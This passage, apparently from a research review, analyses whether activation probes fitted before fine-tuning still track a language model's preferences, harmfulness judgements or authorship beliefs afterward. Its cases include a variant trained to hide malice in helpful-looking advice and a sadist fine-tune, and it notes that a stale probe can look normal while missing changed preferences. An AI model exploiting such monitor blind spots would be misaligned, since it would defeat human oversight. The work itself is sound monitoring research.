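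A regression of the new readings on both the old and the new utilities would then show how far the readings had moved from the old utilities toward the new ones. In the four-outcome example, readings that have moved a fifth of the way equal 0.8 times the old utilities plus 0.2 times the new ones. If the old probe makes errors, the same regression on its readings from before the edit shows how much of the 0.2 weight was already there.

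Pairs of options whose order the edit reversed show most clearly whether a probe returns the old or the new utilities. Among the four outcomes, the edit reverses three of the six pairs: kayak and mug, kayak and horse, and mug and horse. A probe that returns the old utilities gets all three wrong, while one that returns the new utilities gets them all right. The other three pairs keep their order, so they can't distinguish between the two probes.

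Researchers would have to choose these pairs carefully, because noise alone can reverse the measured order of two options with nearly equal utilities. It would be safer to use only pairs on which the model had a clear preference both before and after the edit. They should also test the probe on the old model's activations for the same pairs, since it could already have ordered some of them incorrectly in a way that matches the new preferences.

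The citizen-assembly edit changed between 17.4% and 36.2% of the test answers, or about 440 to 920 of the 2,550 test questions. Even if the model had clear preferences both before and after the edit on only 200 of these, the standard error on the old probe's accuracy would be at most about 3.5 percentage points if the questions were independent. That would be small enough to distinguish a probe that mostly predicts the new preferences from one that mostly predicts the old ones.

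## Results of using pre-edit utility probes on edited models

Gilg and colleagues have applied pre-edit utility probes to fine-tuned models in two experiments. In the first, they applied a probe fitted on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to copies of that model fine-tuned to have different characters, and the probe beat the utility-correlation baseline. In the second, they applied a probe fitted on Qwen-3.5-122B to a copy fine-tuned to be a sadist, and the probe's correlation with the sadist's utilities was close to zero. The options in both experiments were tasks, so they don't test how well a pre-edit probe for outcome descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak", would work.

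### Characters trained into Llama

Sharan Maiya and colleagues released the Llama characters in 2025 with the paper *Open Character Training*. According to *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a forum post that re-examines these models, Maiya and colleagues trained 11 characters into each of three small models. They used distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's replies, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example texts.

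Each character takes the form of a LoRA update. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W as it is during training and learns a correction built from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Gilg and colleagues used models with the correction already added to the weights, so each one plays its character without a persona prompt. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 64, B and A contain about 524,000 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in W. The correction to a single matrix can change that matrix's output in only as many independent directions as its rank. But corrections at different layers add up, so a low rank doesn't guarantee that the probe's direction stays unaffected.

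Ten of the characters are sarcasm, humour, remorse, nonchalance, impulsiveness, sycophancy, poeticism, goodness, a loving character and a mathematical one. The misalignment variant hides malice in advice that looks helpful. (Gilg and colleagues at one point count eleven characters besides misalignment, but they name only ten, and a total of 11 matches the original release.)

Gilg and colleagues used the choices of the original model and each variant to fit separate utilities for 1,000 tasks. They trained probes on the original model's activations at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, then applied them unchanged to the variants. For all 11 variants, the probe at the best layer for that variant predicted its utilities better than the original model's utilities did.

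That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe had five chances to beat each baseline, one at each layer. Suppose the probe were no better than the baseline and came out ahead at any given layer half the time. At a single layer chosen in advance, the chance of winning all 11 comparisons would be 1 in 2,048. If the researchers could pick the best of five layers for each variant, and the layers' errors were independent, the chance would be about 70%. The true figure must lie between these two, because a probe that does well at one layer tends to do well at neighbouring layers.

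Gilg and colleagues also plot the scores at layer 16 for every variant. These scores are a fairer measure of how well the probes would work in practice, because finding the best layer requires the edited model's utilities. In the text, they make the 11-out-of-11 claim only for the best layers.

Choosing a layer this way can turn a narrow loss into a narrow win, but chance alone can't produce a large margin. With 1,000 tasks, the sampling error of a correlation is at most about 0.03. If five scores had independent errors of that size, the best would be about 0.04 too high on average. Real differences between layers could raise the best score further.

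Several of the characters may also have changed the model's preferences very little, since sarcasm and humour are mostly ways of talking. In *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a classifier identified the characters from chat replies with an F1 score of roughly 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The characters were less recognisable when the same models wrote emails as part of a longer job with tools. The training therefore changed how the models chat, but a sarcastic model may still choose nearly the same tasks as before. In that case, the baseline falls below 1 mainly because of measurement noise, and a good probe can beat the baseline without tracking any change in preferences.

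### The misalignment variant

The misalignment variant is the most informative of the 11 because its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's. Measurement noise pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't change its sign, so a probe that still tracked the old preferences should have had a slightly negative score.

Gilg and colleagues write in their figure caption that this variant "shows the largest gain (r = 0.25)". The 0.25 could be the probe's correlation with the new utilities, which would be a gain of 0.39 over the baseline, or it could be the gain itself, which would make the correlation only 0.11. The first reading seems more likely, since r normally stands for a correlation, and a difference between two correlations isn't one. A correlation of 0.25 would also nearly match the probe's score for the prompted persona Damien Kross on Gemma, where the baseline was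 almost the same.

On either interpretation, the old probe is a poor substitute for asking the edited model. If scores and utilities are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.25 means the probe orders about 58% of pairs correctly, and 0.11 means about 54%. Ordering pairs by the old utilities would be right about 46% of the time. The probe's scores seem to have moved in the right direction, but not far enough to be reliable for a single comparison.

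The probe's own errors could account for part of the improvement. Suppose, for example, that the probe correlated at 0.7 with the old utilities before the edit. It could then have scored 0.25 on the new utilities without any change in its readings if its errors correlated at 0.49 with the part of the new utilities that the old ones don't explain. A score of 0.11 would require a correlation of only 0.29. A chance correlation of 0.49 would be surprising, but 0.29 is more plausible, so the ambiguity in the caption affects how strong the evidence is.

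An earlier exchange in the comments on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives some idea of how the other characters behaved. A reader suggested testing these character-trained models, and the author replied that the probes consistently beat the utility correlation, but that this worked less well for characters further from the assistant. He did not yet have access to the misalignment variant. Its large gain is consistent with his reply, because a gain over a very low baseline can be large even if the probe's score is low.

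### A sadist trained into Qwen

For the second experiment, Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B for one pass over 1,485 examples. Half were replies in the voice of a sadist. The other half, included to keep the model coherent, were medical and financial replies from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly more widely.

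About half of the sadistic replies, or roughly 370, followed a prompt describing the sadist. The rest had no such prompt, so that the model would learn to be sadistic by default.

The training worked: in a harmfulness check that required the edited model to choose between tasks, it picked the harmful one 78% of the time and refused 4% of the time. It scored 0.77 on MMLU and 0.64 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both within about a percentage point of the original model. General damage to the model's abilities is therefore unlikely to explain a failed probe.

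Gilg and colleagues then fitted a new probe to the sadist's activations and utilities, and tried each probe on the other model. They used 1,207 tasks for which they had measured both models' utilities.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on the original Qwen | Tested on the sadist |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Sadist | 0.05 | 0.71 |

All four figures are correlations at layer 38 between a probe's readings and the utilities of the model that supplied the activations. The sadist's activations contain information about its preferences, since the new probe extracts it fairly well, but the old probe's weights don't extract it. With 1,207 tasks, sampling error is about 0.03, so the old probe's −0.10 is probably a real negative correlation. It is still tiny, and means the old probe orders about 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

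### Whether the old probe kept the old preferences

A score near zero against the new utilities shows that the old probe doesn't follow the edit. Whether it also suggests that the probe measures nothing useful depends on how the old and new utilities are related. If the edit had reversed the old preferences, a probe that still returned them would score close to −0.94, so a score of −0.10 would show that its output had changed a great deal. But if the old and new utilities were almost unrelated, a probe that returned the old ones perfectly would also score about zero.

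Gilg and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two sets of utilities for this experiment. They report that the average utilities of topics inverted, with security and legal tasks, model manipulation and harmful requests at the top and maths at the bottom. This doesn't necessarily mean the correlation was strongly negative, because tasks within the same topic vary a lot and topic averages hide that variation. For example, Kross also ranked harmful requests highest on Gemma, but his utilities correlated with the Assistant's at only −0.146.

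The interpretation of the −0.10 score depends on the missing correlation. If that correlation was −0.146, as for Kross, and the old probe's readings had not changed at all, its expected score would be 0.94 × −0.146, or about −0.14. The observed score is within sampling error of that value, so the old probe may still have been measuring the original model's preferences.

If the old and new utilities correlated at −0.5, a probe that had correlated at 0.94 with the old utilities would score about −0.47 if its readings were unchanged. It could not score above −0.17, even if its errors correlated with the new utilities as strongly as possible. A score of −0.10 would therefore mean that its readings had moved away from the old preferences without matching the new ones. Unchanged readings can produce that score only if the old and new utilities correlate at between −0.43 and 0.25.

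The two possibilities call for different precautions when monitoring a model. If the probe still returns the old preferences, its output looks normal and gives no warning. If its direction is no longer related to utility, the readings may look odd, with very different scores for similar tasks, for example. Gilg and colleagues could tell which happened without new runs by correlating the old probe's readings on the sadist with the original model's utilities.

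### Why the two experiments differ

Part of the apparent conflict between the two results comes from the scoring. Gilg and colleagues compare the Llama probe with the utility-correlation baseline and the Qwen probe with zero. If the sadist's utilities correlated with the original's at −0.5, a score of −0.10 would beat the baseline by 0.40. That is as large as the misalignment variant's gain on the more generous reading of the caption, so the Qwen experiment would count as a success by the Llama standard. If the utilities correlated at −0.1, the gain would be zero.

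The table compares them with the prompted persona that most resembles them.

| Model and character | Source of the character | Persona prompt during the test | Correlation of old and new utilities | Score of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, Damien Kross | Prompt | Yes | −0.146 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misalignment | Fine-tuning | No | −0.14 | 0.25 (possibly 0.11) |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, sadist | Fine-tuning | Yes | Not reported | −0.10 |

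#### The persona prompt

Gilg and colleagues measured the sadist's utilities and activations with the sadist prompt in place, but the original Qwen had no such prompt. The two models therefore differed in both weights and prompt, and either difference could have caused the low score.

A prompt can make an old probe fail without any fine-tuning. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the Assistant's probe scored −0.16 on the prompted Kross, lower than its counterpart scored on the fine-tuned sadist. There were also signs of this in unedited Qwen, where the Kross prompt shrank the gap between the old probe's scores for harmful and harmless texts but did not reverse it. The sadist's choices depend heavily on whether a task is harmful, so a probe whose scores no longer separated harmful from harmless tasks would predict those choices badly.

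The prompt may therefore explain much of the result, and two more tests would show how much. One would apply the old probe to the original Qwen with the sadist prompt. The other would apply it to the fine-tuned Qwen without the prompt, using newly fitted utilities. The fine-tuned model should still have sadistic preferences without the prompt, since its training included sadistic replies without one. The Llama experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is the cleaner test of a change in weights, even though it uses a smaller model and a choice of layers that makes its results look better.

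#### The range used for comparison

Gilg and colleagues conclude that probes transfer much less well to a persona trained into the weights than to a prompted one. They give a typical range of 0.4 to 0.7 for prompted personas, but that range comes from Gemma, so the two cases differ in model as well as in how the persona was created. The range also suggests stronger transfer than the average over all 42 pairs of prompted personas, which was about 0.44.

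Most of those personas were also much milder than a sadist. The closest match is the Assistant's probe applied to Kross, which scored 0.243 in the paper and −0.16 in the earlier post. The Qwen score is between the two, slightly above −0.16, so these data don't establish that fine-tuning harms transfer more than a prompt does.

#### Noise

The sadist's utilities were probably less reliable than the original model's. Gilg and colleagues attribute the new probe's lower score of 0.71 partly to a smaller test set and partly to refusals caused by the training, which distort the fitted utilities. (A refusal rate of 4% on the harmfulness check suggests that refusals alone had a limited effect.)

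However, noise can't explain the old probe's failure. Leaving aside chance, the new probe could reach 0.71 only if the measured utilities correlated with the sadist's true utilities at 0.71 or more. Noise can therefore have reduced the old probe's correlation to no less than 0.71 times its true value. If the old probe had correlated with the true utilities at 0.4, it would still have scored at least 0.28. It scored −0.10, and the largest possible correction for noise only changes that to −0.14, which is no better.

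#### Architecture and size

In Qwen, a component called a router chooses which parts of the network process each token. If fine-tuning changed the router's choices, a task's activations could change for reasons unrelated to preferences. Gilg and colleagues don't test this. But Qwen's probe nearly always found the targeted task when one sentence of a biography changed, so the architecture doesn't prevent a probe from following preferences in general. Any explanation based on architecture therefore has to involve the fine-tuning too.

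The effect of model size is harder to assess. Gilg and colleagues suggest that only small models compress the preferences of different characters into shared directions, which would fit a success on Llama and a failure on Qwen. But with only one model of each size, any other difference between the two would fit equally well. The other models in the *Open Character Training* release, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, are also small, so they could show whether the Llama result holds in other model families but would help little with the question of size. Testing that would require training the same character in the same way into a small and a large model from one family.

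#### The edit itself

The sadist may also be a stronger edit than the misalignment variant. The misalignment variant's utilities are only weakly opposed to the original model's, and it may still choose many ordinary tasks because it was trained to disguise malice as help. This explanation fits the forum author's remark that transfer worked less well for distant characters. But without the correlation between the sadist's old and new utilities, we can't tell which edit changed the preferences more.

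The training methods also differ. Half of the sadist's training examples were medical and financial replies, which could have changed activations in ways that have little to do with cruelty. Training Llama-3.1-8B with the sadist's method could test this. If the old probe failed there too, the training method would be a better explanation than model size or architecture.

Despite these differences, both edits trained the model to write replies in character, and neither is known to have trained it on choices between options. In-character training normally presents one request at a time, as Gilg and colleagues do when they collect activations for a probe, so it can fairly directly change what the probe reads. The citizen-assembly edit by Mazeika and colleagues trained only the answers to comparisons and penalised changes to activations on ordinary text. An old probe might well track that kind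 of edit less accurately than it tracked the Llama characters, but this is an inference from the training methods.

### A narrower claim

Gilg and colleagues already knew about the Qwen failure when they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas" in an earlier abstract. They reported the failure in an appendix to that version. In its discussion section, they described the transfer as essentially zero in both directions and warned that the experiment used only one fine-tuning recipe. In the later abstract, they claim only that some preference information transfers between prompted personas, which is closer to the results they already had.

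The narrower claim is also easier to defend for prompted personas, since the Assistant's probe tracked Kross's preferences only weakly. For fine-tuned characters, the evidence that even "some information transfers" comes mainly from the misalignment variant of one small model. The probe's wins on the milder Llama characters are consistent with transfer but could have occurred without it.

### Related evidence from other training

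Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, also changed a model's weights and compared it with the original. They studied states that affect behaviour as welfare would, without assuming that the model feels anything. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, it showed more frustration and became more likely to break rules. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced the frustration.

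These results concern frustration and rule-breaking, so they don't show whether an old utility probe works on the edited model. But Jhaveri and colleagues propose a control that the Qwen experiment lacks: giving the original and fine-tuned models the same conversation history and checking whether they still differ. Any remaining difference must come from the weights. The same control for the sadist would mean testing both versions of Qwen with the prompt, or both without it.

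Jhaveri and colleagues also cite work by Berg and Kaiser on OLMo, a family of open models with published checkpoints from successive stages of training. Berg and Kaiser looked for directions that represent valence, or how good or bad something is. These directions hardly changed between the pretrained model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after further training on pairs of better and worse replies.

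In the 32-billion-parameter model, however, the effect of this hidden valence on choices was almost absent in the pretrained version and appeared during the last of the three stages. This was ordinary assistant training, not an attempt to edit particular preferences, and a valence direction may differ from a utility probe's direction. But the training left the valence direction nearly intact while changing how much the model's choices depended on it. If a preference edit did the same to a utility probe's direction, a probe trained before the edit could mispredict the model's choices afterward.

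## How probes for other properties fare after fine-tuning

Two experiments are too few to show what usually happens to an old utility probe. Researchers have more experience with probes for other properties, such as whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is true or who wrote a text. Results from those probes help show which outcomes are common when a model's weights change.

### Harmful requests

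In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in four base models, which have had no assistant training. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two models built from the same base. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

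The requests came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probe is a logistic regression, a linear probe that gives the probability that a prompt is unsafe. Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and rescaled them with the base model's means and standard deviations, even for the new models, so no part of the probe could adapt to those models.

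The AUCs below give the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. The angles measure how far fine-tuning turned the direction that separates safe and unsafe prompts.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC on the distilled model | AUC on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (34.9°) | 0.872 (33.6°) |
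| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35.1°) | 0.925 (24.2°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31.2°) | 0.926 (17.4°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (30.5°) | 0.938 (17.1°) |

The old probes did about as well on the new models as on the original ones. On prompts from a second collection, OR-Bench, the changes in their AUCs ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Small losses are still possible, since the uncertainty range for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a loss of at least 0.045.

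A probe can also keep working after fine-tuning because the model barely changed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried versions of the base models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying examples to imitate. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, so Tsatsos left these versions out of the main comparison. For the distilled models, the similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96.

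### How the direction can turn while the probe still works

The angles in the table are for the safety direction, which runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. A turn of 35° does not necessarily ruin a probe with fixed weights, because its loss in performance depends on how much of the difference between the classes still lies along those weights.

A useful measure of this is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations of the scores within a class. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width,

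AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

A d′ of 0 corresponds to guessing, a d′ of 1 to an AUC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92. A negative d′ means the scores tend to put the classes in the wrong order.

Suppose activations have two entries, the averages of the two classes differ by (2, 0), and the standard deviation within each class is 1 in every direction. A probe with weights (1, 0) has a d′ of 2. If fine-tuning rotates the difference by 31° without changing its length, it becomes (1.71, 1.03). The old probe's d′ falls to 1.71, and its AUC only from 0.92 to 0.89. In general, such a rotation multiplies d′ by the cosine of the angle, which stays close to 1 for moderate angles.

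Fine-tuning can also turn the direction without making the old probe worse. If it leaves the first entry unchanged and adds a difference of 1.2 in the second, the averages differ by (2, 1.2). The direction has again turned by 31°, but the old probe uses only the first entry, so its d′ stays at 2. A new probe could use both entries and reach 2.33.

The distilled models seem to combine the two cases. On the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.930. The 35.1° angle between the old and new probes would by itself lower this to about 0.886 for the old probe, which scored 0.897. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of the new probes' d′, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the angles alone. Tsatsos treats this difference as exploratory because it rests on four models and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

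Distillation turned most of 38 other directions by amounts similar to the harmfulness direction. Tsatsos built these from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The angle did not predict how the AUC would change.

### What a stable AUC can hide

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether they have risen or fallen overall. The same probes, with the same threshold, wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. More generally, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a fixed probe's scores can become unreliable during fine-tuning even though a newly fitted probe separates the classes about as well as before.

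The probes may also be stable partly because of the wording of the prompts. For comparison, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.728, well below the probes, but on OR-Bench it was 0.640, only slightly below the lowest of the probes on the base models, which ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. Fine-tuning doesn't change the words of a prompt, so a probe that partly detects alarming words could keep working after almost any edit.

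### Who wrote the text

Tsatsos averaged over the end of the prompt, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined this in six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. (Post-training is all the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.) Each prompt contained a German text, which was a short chat message, a newspaper segment or a textbook summary, and the question of whether a human or an AI had written it.

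Laubrock trained authorship probes on each of two versions of a model and tested them on the other version. The transfer deficit is how much lower a probe's d′ is than that of a probe trained and tested on the same version. At the tokens of the text itself, the average deficit across models was at most 0.15 at every depth.

Many of those probes already had the highest d′ that the number of texts allowed, which makes small losses hard to detect. The chat messages are a better test, since the probes trained and tested on the same version had a d′ of only 1.30 to 2.48. The largest loss in d′ there was 0.16, which would lower an AUC of 0.82 to 0.79. Laubrock rescaled each version's activations with that version's own statistics, which partly refits the probe and makes this test more lenient than the one Tsatsos used.

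The results were different at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There, the average deficit in the top third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. Training a new probe didn't always help. In four of the six model families, new probes on the post-trained version separated at least one set of texts less well than probes on the base version. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, d′ fell by 0.90 on the textbook summaries. OLMo 2 had no such decline. For Apertus, an open model with published training stages, the new probes did worse on the chat messages but better on the newspaper segments.

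The models' own answers got worse too. Laubrock calculated d′ from how strongly each model favoured "AI" over "human" for each text, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average. To find out where the change came from, Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. On the textbook summaries, d′ was 0.43 for the Apertus base model's answers and −0.04 for the fine-tuned version's. Copying the base model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned version at layer 16, halfway through the network, made no real difference, but copying its activations for the tokens after the text raised the fine-tuned version's d′ to 0.41.

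The text's activations changed somewhat. Copying them in the lower layers of Apertus transferred part of the difference between the versions, but copying them in OLMo 2 had no effect at any layer. From the middle of both networks onward, the difference was in the activations at the tokens after the text.

A preference edit that worked the same way would change how the model chooses but not how it represents the description, as seemed likely for the citizen-assembly edit. A probe trained on the description's tokens before the edit would then miss the change.

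Utility probes, however, often read the marker that closes the user's message, which lies between the two positions Laubrock compares. Laubrock cites work by Minder and colleagues suggesting that much of what chat training adds appears at such markers. Fine-tuning may therefore affect an old utility probe at the closing marker more than the small deficits at the text's own tokens suggest.

### Training the answer directly

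Laubrock also ran a training experiment that, like the citizen-assembly edit, rewarded particular answers to two-option questions. Laubrock trained the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled authorship questions about news texts. On new authorship questions about news texts, the model's answers had a d′ of 4.28, compared with −0.30 after training on the conversations alone. The probes at the text's tokens changed little.

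A few labelled choices can therefore greatly change a model's answers with little effect on what probes extract from the text. But OLMo already represented the features that distinguish human from AI news, so it only had to learn to use them. Matching a citizen assembly's votes may require the model to combine features in new ways, which could change the activations more.

The new skill also had unexpected effects outside the training material. It improved answers about newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but the d′ for answers about chat messages was −0.58. The features that marked AI news did not mark AI chat messages in the same way. After a preference edit, it would also be worth testing a probe on options unlike those used in training, because the new preferences might not extend to them as intended.

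### Truth and refusal

In Laubrock's experiments on truth, fine-tuning sometimes changed the representation of the text itself. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes fitted at the last token of each version separated true from false statements almost perfectly, but some base models made little use of this information in their answers. The d′ of the answers was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised these to 3.36 and 4.54 (the maximum for this test), respectively.

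In OLMo 2, much of the improvement came from the statement's own tokens. Copying their activations at layer 12 from the fine-tuned version into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. Copying still produced 75% when the statement came before the question, so that its activations could not depend on the task. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations produced at most 23% of the improvement, and none when the statement came first. The same stage of training can therefore change how one model represents an input but mainly change how another model uses it.

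Laubrock also fitted a truth probe to simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and tested it on negated statements in the same version of the model. Its d′ was −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model. The probe seems to have detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". In the fine-tuned versions, the same procedure gave +0.69 and +3.05. Laubrock fitted new probes at each stage, so the result is not direct evidence about how old probes fare after fine-tuning. But it shows that training can change what a direction labelled "truth" measures on statements outside the probe's training set.

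Refusal may be less stable than information about the request itself. Tsatsos cites Nguyen and colleagues, who found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the post-training method, and that some methods produce a distinct mechanism. Preferences are arguably closer to refusal than to harmfulness, since preferences and refusals both concern what the model does.

### Preferred and rejected answers

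Some probes concern preferences other than the model's own. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small assistants with six methods for making answers more like those evaluators prefer. PPO and GRPO reward answers the model generates during training, while DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO use existing answers marked as better or worse. All six runs used versions of UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with rated answers.

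For each pair of answers to a prompt, the researchers subtracted the activation for the rejected answer from the activation for the chosen one. They trained a probe to distinguish these differences from the same differences with their signs reversed, which amounts to predicting which of the two answers the evaluators preferred. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Further training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
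|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| PPO | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| SimPO | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| ORPO | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |
| KTO | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |

The effect depends on the method and the model. DPO and ORPO made the evaluators' preferences harder to extract from Llama and Qwen but had little effect on SmolLM. Some of this may come from general damage to the models, since ORPO also cut Llama's average score on MT-Bench, a test of answer quality, from 6.33 to 2.12. KTO's high scores also call for some caution, because the researchers drew each method's probe data from the matching version of UltraFeedback, and KTO's version differed from the others.

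The best layer sometimes moved a long way. In Llama it was layer 11 before training, layer 24 after KTO and layer 25 after ORPO. The layer-by-layer curves tend to have one peak in the lower half of the network and another in the upper half, so a small change in the peaks' heights could make the best layer jump. An old probe at a fixed layer could still miss information that had become easier to extract at another layer.

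Sinha and colleagues attribute DPO's lower scores to a rotation of features that the original and trained models share. Rotation can't be the whole explanation, because they fitted new probes to every model, and a new probe can follow any rotation that affects all activations equally. For the new probe's accuracy to fall, the features must also have moved relative to one another, or the two kinds of answer must have become less distinct.

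Every probe was new, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe trained before fine-tuning would still have worked. The probes also predict the evaluators' preferences rather than the model's utilities, and those preferences need not match the model's own choices. Higher accuracy after KTO therefore shows that the evaluators' preferences became easier to extract, but not whether the model adopted them.

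### When the right answer changes

In nearly all these experiments, fine-tuning did not change the correct label of each input. A request for help with killing a person was still unsafe, a textbook summary still had the same author, and Bokaro was still in India. An old probe could therefore succeed by giving the same outputs as before. After a preference edit, those outputs would be wrong because the utilities the probe should predict have changed.

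In the earlier example with the kayak and the horse, a probe whose readings didn't change would pass a test like Tsatsos and Laubrock's, in which the old labels still count as correct, but its readings would correlate at only 0.10 with the model's new preferences. Those preferences could be encoded in a change perpendicular to the probe's weights, the kind of change that didn't make the harmfulness probes worse.

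A chat model still needs to recognise harmful requests, so its training doesn't push it to discard that information. But if a model's choices depend on an internal valuation, a preference edit would tend to change that valuation. The old probe's readings on the fine-tuned Llama characters suggest that this can happen, while its near-zero score on the Qwen sadist is compatible with readings that stayed the same. It would therefore be too pessimistic to conclude that old utility probes usually return old utilities.

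One condition in Laubrock's training experiment comes closer to a preference edit. It taught OLMo to call the more formal texts "AI" regardless of who wrote them, so the labels matched the true authorship only half the time. An authorship probe fitted before this training could be run on the trained model and scored against both the true authors and the new labels. This would show whether the probe's readings had moved towards the answers the model had learned to give. Unlike a preference, though, authorship has a correct answer that training can't change, so the model might still represent the true author even when it gives the wrong answer.

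## Refitting the probe on the edited model

Refitting a probe means fitting it again from scratch on the edited model. The researcher has to collect new forced choices from the edited model, because a preference edit changes the utilities the probe should predict as well as the activations. Utility probes therefore take more work to maintain than most probes. By contrast, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* repeatedly refits a harmfulness probe with the same labelled texts, since a harmful text stays harmful however the model changes.

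Collecting the edited model's choices takes most of the compute. If each of 6,000 tasks appears in about 15 comparisons, the model has to make about 45,000 choices, while collecting the activations takes only 6,000 short runs. Fewer tasks may be enough, since Gilg and colleagues used 1,000 for the Llama characters.

The researcher also has to choose the layer, token and regularisation strength again, using validation options that appear in neither the training nor the test set. Gilg and colleagues tried six depths for the Qwen sadist, and layer 38 was again the best. The new probe at that layer reached a correlation of 0.71 but put only 66% of pairs in the right order. Reporting a second refitted probe with the old layer and settings also helps, because a fresh search gives the new probe an advantage that the old one didn't have.

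Refitting usually works when the labels stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fine-tuned two models of 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested probes for properties such as harmfulness and personal information. New probes recovered a median of 98% of the performance the old ones had lost. A new probe also need not require more labels after further training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new truth probes made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on the base model, whatever the number of training labels.

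### Correcting the offset and scale

The easiest repair keeps the probe's weights and adjusts its readings. The researcher subtracts the new average reading, divides by the new standard deviation, and converts the result to the old scale. This requires no new choice data.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show how much such a correction can matter. They set the thresholds of harmfulness probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probes to updated models. In 11 of 18 cases, the share of harmless prompts flagged changed by at least a factor of two, and in the worst case it rose to 15%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the nine cases of their first phase, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

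This repair leaves a utility probe's ranking of the options unchanged, so it helps only if someone uses the absolute scores, for example to flag every task below a threshold.

Restoring the old probe's average reading can even hide a problem. In the earlier example of a common shift, all four of the probe's readings became negative. Restoring their old average returns them to (2, 1, −1, −2), which looks normal but exactly matches the old utilities.

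### Mapping the new activations onto the old ones

A second repair also needs no new choices. The researcher runs the same texts through both models, fits a map that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. Duan tried this in 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. The old probe needed repair in 111 of them, and in all 111 the map recovered at least half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, had similar success in all nine cases with small models. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the drift, so the activations had also stretched or sheared.

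After a preference edit, accurately mapping the new activations back to the old ones would be a drawback, because a more accurate map removes more of the edit. A perfect map would recover every old activation, so the probe would return exactly the old utilities.

Fitting the map on neutral text, such as encyclopaedia entries, might undo general drift while preserving the changes specific to the options. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model with edited preferences. Even if it worked, the readings might still need correcting for offset and scale. When Shire and Kim realigned activations with a map fitted by ridge regression, the share of harmless prompts flagged was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases they examined.

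### Fitting on a few new labels

With new utilities for a modest number of options, a researcher can correct the old weights instead of replacing them. Write w for the old weights, v for the correction and μ′ for the new utilities. On the new activations, ridge regression then minimises

Σ(μ′i − w·xi − v·xi)² + α Σ vj²

The refit is an ordinary ridge probe fitted to the old probe's errors, with a new constant. A large α keeps the result close to the old probe, which works well when there are only a few labels. Lowering α lets the weights move further, but more labels are then needed to keep them from fitting noise.

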